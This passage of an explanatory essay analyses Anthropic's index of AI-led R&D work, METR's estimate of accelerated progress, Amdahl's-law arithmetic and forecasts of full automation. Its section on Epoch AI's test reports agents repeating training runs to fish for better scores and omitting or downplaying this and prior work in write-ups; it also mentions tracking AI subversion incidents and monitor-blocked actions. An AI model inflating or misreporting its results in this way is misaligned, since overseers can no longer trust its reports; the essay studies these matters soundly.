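| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run or releasing a model |
| 8. Researchers' time | How people divide their hours, including time spent checking AI's work |
| 9. Oversight reviews | How many of AI's outputs have defects, and how closely people had checked them |
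| 10. Subversion incidents | The number and severity of AI's attempts to undermine real research |
| 11. Headcount | The number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their performance varies |
| 12. Compute use | How a lab divides computing power among its activities |
| 13. Capital share | Spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI R&D spending |
| 14. Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and how much human approval each one needs |

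The index reports none of these directly, but the other two measurements in Anthropic's September post partly overlap with them. The split of computing power between safety and other research is a version of metric 12. The count of agent actions that a monitor blocked is related to metric 10, but it may include forbidden actions that an agent attempted by mistake. Chan and colleagues propose that labs record the severity of each incident and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

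Metric 9 would add the most to the 26% figure, because an AL4 rating doesn't show how well people check the work. A lab would take random samples of code changes, data analyses and training logs, and record what kind of human review each received. It would then track defects, how serious they were and when someone found them. If serious defects became more common as the share of work led by AI rose, staff might be handing over work faster than they could check it. Defects are easier to define in code than in research, where a flawed conclusion may go unnoticed for years.

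Permission lists would help show whether rules requiring human approval kept work out of AL5 in August. If the rules allowed agents to work alone and staff still stepped in, that would suggest the agents weren't ready or staff didn't trust them.

The survey on high-stakes decisions would show where AI has influence without leading. For a decision to launch a large training run, respondents would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A manager could make the final choice every time and still follow Claude's advice in nearly every case. Researchers may understate this influence to protect their reputations, and labs may not want to publish the answers because doing so could reveal their strategy.

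Some of the other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A shrinking research staff could indicate automation, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before AI can do everything, so a lab might hire more people as Claude leads more of the work. The capital share could rise because agents were replacing staff or because the lab had bought more chips for training. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, possibly as industry-wide totals.

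## Share of work led and speed of progress

The 26% figure measures who leads the work at Anthropic, not how fast it goes. The definition of AL4 doesn't mention time, so a repair that Claude leads in two hours instead of three days would count, and so would a data-cleaning job that takes Claude as long as it would take a person, while the engineer does something else. Faster work also doesn't always mean the next model is finished sooner. If Claude summarises test results by Monday instead of Thursday, but the team has to wait until Friday for a training run, the project finishes on the same day.

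R&D acceleration has two meanings. One is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period, which evaluators can estimate from test scores. The other is how much faster they improve than they would without AI's help. This is harder to measure because no lab repeats all its research without AI for comparison.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job with several parts: the slowest remaining steps limit the whole. If each part took a share *s* of the original time and now goes *k* times faster, then:

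overall speedup = 1 / (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + s₃/k₃ + …)

In Anthropic's August figures, 26% of the work is at AL4, roughly 65% at AL3 and 9% below that. To illustrate with invented speedups, suppose AL4 work goes five times faster than it would without AI, AL3 work goes twice as fast and the rest goes at the same speed.

1 / (0.26/5 + 0.65/2 + 0.09/1) = 1 / 0.467 ≈ 2.1

A project that once took 100 days now takes about 47. The AL4 work has shrunk from 26 days to about five, and the AL3 work now fills about 70% of the remaining time. The overall speedup therefore depends much more on how fast the AL3 work goes than on how fast Claude is when it leads.

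| Change to the example | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.1 |
| AL4 work takes no time at all | 2.4 |
| AL4 work goes no faster than before | 1.5 |
| AL3 work goes 1.2 times faster instead of twice as fast | 1.5 |
| AL3 work goes four times faster instead of twice as fast | 3.3 |
| The share of work at AL4 doubles to 52%, leaving 39% at AL3 | 2.6 |

Doubling the share of work led, from 26% to 52%, makes the whole project only about 20% faster. Doubling the speedup at AL3 makes it more than 50% faster but doesn't change the index. Even if all the AL3 and AL4 work took no time, the 9% of work that isn't sped up would limit the overall speedup to about 11x.

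The calculation requires each part's share of working time before AI, and Anthropic's percentages may be weighted some other way. It also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but a team can often drop or work around a slow step. Still, Anthropic described its bottleneck in human code review as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

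### Computing power as a second limit

When staff work faster, the chips still run experiments at the same speed. Suppose an idea takes ten days to test, with five for people to write the code and study the results and five for the experiment to run. If people do their part 2.1 times faster, the test takes a little over seven days, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Even if their part took no time, the test would still take five days. Thinking of more ideas wouldn't help much either if other experiments were already using all the chips.

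This example is too rigid, because people can partly make up for scarce computing power. With more time, they can choose experiments more carefully, try an idea on a smaller model first or catch a bug before it ruins a run. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. Redwood Research uses this version for AI research:

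research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Redwood estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from training models with more computing power. If that third continues at its old rate, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast (2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3).

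### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to estimate the speed of progress from Anthropic's own data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They could also date unreleased models by when most employees gained access to them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR neither requested nor received access to try those models. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data and redact the report.

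METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence it could publish was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

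Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are becoming less informative as models approach the maximum scores, and they mostly test tasks with clear answers. METR considers the link to broader, real-world ability uncertain.

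The result also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. In dprkay's Shortform (dprkay, 2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, though less than a doubling.

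### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's headline figure of two compares the current speed of Anthropic's progress with its past speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, progress without AI would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2), rather than twice as fast.

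METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. One candidate is reinforcement learning for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time such models were introduced. Nobody attributed that jump to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress had a similar single jump a year later, so Anthropic might have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, only later.

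This explanation would also help account for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since METR's baseline period includes many months after OpenAI had sped up. AI could still have contributed a lot, because the two causes could overlap or one could take over from the other. METR's view is close to the second possibility, with a mixture of causes at first and mainly AI by October.

Readers can't check this account because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra (2026) makes this point in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* but accepts METR's conclusion. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

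METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material covers key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR for much of the explanation. They also have to trust its finding, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

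METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore didn't verify the compute split in Anthropic's September post.

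### What the assessment adds to the index

METR based its public estimate of speed on benchmark scores, not automation levels. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores, analyses of AI speedup, forecasts and interviews. The summary doesn't list the index, although METR may have seen it among the data on AI use. METR's published conclusions don't confirm the 26% figure or depend on it.

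The share of work Claude leads and the speed of progress are loosely connected. Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster around October 2025, but Claude led only about 1% of the work in February or March 2026, so the work it led can hardly explain the first few months of the acceleration. Closely directed work at AL3 and better reinforcement learning could each explain some of it.

Between February and August, the share of work led rose by about 25 percentage points. nostalgebraist describes the benchmark trend since late 2025 as roughly a straight line, but cautions that the data are sparse and noisy. The large rise in the share led therefore didn't produce an obvious second jump in speed. It may do so later, since a model's scores reflect work done months before the model was finished. AI may also have to do more each month just to keep progress at the same speed, because the easiest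 improvements are made first.

### Converting faster labour into faster progress

The dispute over how much labour it takes to double progress began with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's staff had reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help roughly ten times as much as it then did before overall progress doubled. Taken literally, that estimate means staff would have to become about 40 times as productive.

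Redwood thought this bar was much too high. It estimated that progress would double if labour became about five times as fast, and it understood a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about eight times. By "labour speedup", Redwood means that everyone at the company does everything faster, including meetings, reading and thinking, but without AI. Making everyone five times as fast in this sense is worth more than having five times as many employees. A labour speedup is also very different from the share of work that AI does. Redwood finds it hard to convert such a share into a speedup, partly because people may spend much of their time learning enough about a job to tell the AI what to do.

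In Redwood's model, research has to go 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, because training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The labour speedup this requires depends heavily on labour's exponent in the formula. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, but it finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The last row below adds the exponent that would roughly match Anthropic's estimate.

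| Labour's exponent | Labour speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.30 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 39 |

Anthropic's figure requires labour to matter slightly less than Redwood's lowest plausible value allows. But Redwood doubted that the staff's fourfold figure measured a labour speedup. It guessed that the labour speedup at the time was only about 1.55 times, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. If staff overestimate how much AI helps them, 40 on their scale could correspond to a much smaller true speedup, and Anthropic's estimate would be less extreme than it looks.

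METR researcher Thomas Kwa based his estimate on the eightfold rise in code per engineer instead of the survey. He assumed that researchers had originally spent half their time coding, and he combined code and other work in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. If AI helps only with the code, researchers' total output then rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The result changes little if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other than this function assumes. If they are harder to substitute, an eightfold rise in code means that coding has become extremely fast, which leaves researchers much more time for other work. If they are easier to substitute, a smaller coding speedup is enough to produce the same rise because researchers spend more of their time coding.

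The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers working with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable jobs. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's central estimate of this effect, lowers the labour speedup to about 2.1. A colleague objected that much of the new code might also have very little value, in which case the amount of useful code might have risen only about 2.5-fold, giving a speedup of 1.6. Kwa still thought the speedup was probably above 2 and considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

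Kwa also used Redwood's formula and found that a labour speedup of about 3.5 would double the pace of research. Redwood's figure was higher, at 5.3, because Redwood was calculating the speed of overall progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

After METR's assessment, Cotra worked in the opposite direction, using the speedup in progress to estimate the speedup in labour. If training compute grows no faster than before, improvements in methods have to come perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this range to two to three because METR's results were uncertain. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding those improvements, the labour speedup has to be the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten because Anthropic had already used up easier improvements during several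 months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times from its internal models.

These later figures make Anthropic's April estimate look too conservative. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report already put the acceleration just below twofold, although the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Staff estimates had risen about threefold since the spring, not tenfold. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it isn't independent evidence that it did. If reinforcement learning explains most of the acceleration, the labour speedup could be far below tenfold.

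The answer also matters for how soon computing power will hold research back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour couldn't have doubled progress if computing power were as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe. But Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will limit progress later, especially if some improvements can be discovered only by training larger models.

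A tenfold labour speedup is hard to reconcile with the August index under Amdahl's law. If the 9% of work below AL3 had gained no speed, the rest would have to go about 91 times faster to make the whole ten times faster. If only 2% had gained no speed, the rest would have to go about 12 times faster. The two estimates could still be compatible if AI also sped up the work below AL3, if that work took less time than its share of the index suggests, or if automation advanced considerably between August and October. To help determine which explanation holds, Anthropic would need to publish how much time each kind of work took before AI and how much it takes now.

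## How far AL4 is from full automation

Anthropic rated none of its AI R&D at AL5 in August. If one category reached AL5, little would change outside it. For example, agents might repair every broken data pipeline without supervision, but people would still decide which data to collect and what to train on it. Agents already handle larger jobs with very little instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one case. Someone at OpenAI still had to decide to make Luna and ask for it, but after a brief prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model chose the training settings, selected the chips and ran the script for Luna's post-training, the stage that follows pretraining.

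With most categories at AL5, a lab would resemble one of the futures Anthropic sketched in its June essay, in which AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people could then do the work of one with 10,000 or even 100,000. The models would still need people to tell them what to build next, so this would not be recursive self-improvement in the essay's strict sense.

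Recursive self-improvement requires AL5 in every category, and even that might not be enough. The list of categories dates from July, so it leaves out any work people have taken up since. The process also has to repeat. If a model trained a successor unaided, but the successor got stuck and needed human researchers, the lab would have automated only one generation of models.

### Why a rising share doesn't give a date

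The share of work that Claude leads rose by about 25 percentage points in half a year. This rise implies that AL5 is near only if the step from AL4 to AL5 is about as large as the step from AL3 to AL4, no category of work is especially hard to automate, and people stop supervising once they can.

The steps between automation levels are not necessarily equal. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability in general has no measure with equal steps. An extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but an extra point on a benchmark can stand for a small improvement or a large one. The last step, from AL4 to AL5, depends on whether people still check the result.

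At AL4, Claude can be wrong fairly often and still be very useful because a person catches the errors, but at AL5 any error the agents miss remains in the work. In a hypothetical 50-step project where Claude gets each step right 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, Claude would succeed without help only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time, making a tenth as many errors. Real projects are more forgiving, since agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes. For a short job with an obvious test of success, such as a pipeline repair, moving from AL4 to AL5 may not require a better model. The speed at which work reached AL4 is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to reach AL5.

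Full automation can't happen until the slowest of Anthropic's 378 narrow categories reaches AL5, but the headline figure, the share led, can rise for a long time through progress in the faster ones. If each category independently had a 99% chance of reaching AL5 by some date, the chance that all of them would reach it by then would be about 2% (0.99³⁷⁸ ≈ 0.02). The true odds would be higher because the categories are not independent, since a better model helps with most of them at once.

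People may also keep supervising work after they are no longer needed. A law or an agreement between labs that required a human signature for every large training run would keep that work at AL4. But if overworked engineers stop opening the reports that a group of agents sends them, the work moves to AL5 even if a third of the results are wrong. Readers would therefore need some evidence about the quality of the work to tell whether the first AL5 rating in the index meant that Claude had become more competent or that people had become less careful.

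### Tests of unaided research

Outside researchers have tried to measure how well AI does research without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises one such test, which Epoch AI ran in October. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a new post-training technique, then compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

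Epoch AI scored each agent by how much of SDPO's improvement it achieved. If SDPO raised a test score from 50 to 60, for example, an agent that reached 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods available to it. A more generous assessment gave it 35%, but the 15% figure corrects for its technique making training much slower. Owen's longer report of the same name (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement.

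Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. A supervisor at AL4 might catch these problems. At AL5, the inflated results could become the starting point for the next round of experiments.

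Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with an idea and implementing it are both still obstacles.

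The comparison is hard on the agents because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that human researchers try do not. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The comparison also covers only one technique and two models. In Anthropic's April safety project, agents had done far better than two human researchers on an open problem with a fixed goal, but researchers had already worked hard on post-training methods, which may have left fewer easy gains to find. Owen and Bye still judge AI to be far from automating AI R&D, but they say progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

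Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar result in July with two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering for both, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the pattern fits the index's finding a month later that Claude led much of the work while people still judged its quality.

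Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work. In February, Anson Ho, who helped write the automation scale, tested AI on the tasks in his job. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI then turned his attempt into a regular series. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standards Epoch AI expects of human work. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the requirements, with an average score of 65%.

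In November, Hong tested six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, even though those two had the highest scores on the organisation's index of general capability. This evidence is more recent than the SDPO test, and the tasks come from real jobs. But those jobs involve studying AI, so they overlap only partly with the work of building it. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still save a great deal of time, but it falls below AL5 because someone has to find and fix the other third.

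In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which are closer to a lab's own work and include some centred on R&D. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it occasionally misread detailed instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

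METR relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic for that conclusion, because its tasks were no longer hard enough to show what Mythos 5 couldn't do. When a model passes nearly every task, the tester learns only that its limits lie somewhere higher. METR had the same trouble with the earlier Mythos Preview, which it estimated could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. In November, METR reported from its tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

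### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, deal with automated R&D through the speed of progress. The version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it meets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
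- The plausible cause is that AI is automating AI R&D, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Neither condition mentions automation levels, and the policy took effect two months before Anthropic published the index. No AL figure triggers an obligation under this threshold, whether the AI-led share is 26% or 100%. A rising share could still support the argument that AI is causing an acceleration. But a lab could cross the threshold with no work at AL5 if closely supervised agents sped up the work enough. It could also have most of its work at AL4 and stay below the threshold because a shortage of chips delayed its experiments.

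Anthropic applied the policy in its August Risk Report, which covered February to mid-July. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic still rated the danger from automated R&D as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its models scored close to the maximum on its best task-based tests, so Anthropic could no longer cite failed tests as evidence that the models were incapable of the work, and its argument depended more on estimates of speed.

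Those estimates were close to the cutoff. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought it more informative to call that about two than below two. This is a fair criticism, since nobody can measure the speed of AI progress to within 2%.

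This helps explain why METR, in its review of the report, rated the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models as low but still thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. The threshold concerns how fast capabilities improve, and models can speed up research considerably while people still control them. METR also calls the threshold an early warning, which is useful only if it comes before the danger.

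By early November, Anthropic had stated in its prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had, because METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Whether it had depends largely on how strictly one reads the two conditions together. If overall progress has to double and AI only has to be the plausible main cause, METR's central estimate just about qualifies. If AI's contribution has to double progress by itself, the estimate falls short, because METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7. Both figures have wide margins of error. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, and given the wording of its prospectus, it presumably expects to meet the threshold soon.

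### What could come next

Several forecasters think AI could take over nearly all the remaining work within about a year. The members of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts earlier after METR's assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the members forecast that one would probably arrive during 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

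They define their milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A lab could pass that point before all its work reached AL5, because AI and people together might still do better than AI alone. The lab would then have good reason to keep its people, and some of the work would stay at AL4.

The case for a very fast takeover is that progress compounds, because better models speed up research, which produces still better models sooner. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of this process would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. But each advance also uses up an easier idea, so the next one takes more work to find. If the first advance takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, even an endless series fits into 30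 months (6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30). If each later advance instead takes 20% longer, the fourth alone takes more than ten months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours the first pattern for now.

Recent forecasts have also tended to be too slow. Mowshowitz notes that the well-known AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. But the new forecasts are not fully independent. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both changed their views because of METR's assessment, so if METR overestimated how much AI contributed to the acceleration, both forecasts lose much of their support.

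The opposing view is that people still do the hardest part. In June, Anthropic described human researchers' remaining advantage as "research taste and judgment", which includes choosing the problems that matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. The tests of unaided research found weaknesses in these areas. Mythos 5 focused on the wrong measures of success, and the agents in Epoch AI's test presented lucky runs as progress. A lab can't fix such faults by running more agents, because people would then have more unreliable results to check.

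Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving here as well. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude to propose the next step after showing it only what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's proposal was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, though it also depends on a Claude judge. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, which is easier to choose than which investigation to start.

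The June essay also questions how much of AI research needs rare insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Anthropic acknowledges that the trend could flatten, either because good judgement doesn't come from more data and computing power or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. It considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure had levelled off by June.

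A large acceleration may not require full automation. If setting the direction is only a few per cent of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can steer far more research. Anthropic expects progress to keep compounding under those conditions even if Claude never develops good research taste. A lab working this way could move much faster than any lab does today while its most important categories are still at AL4 or below.
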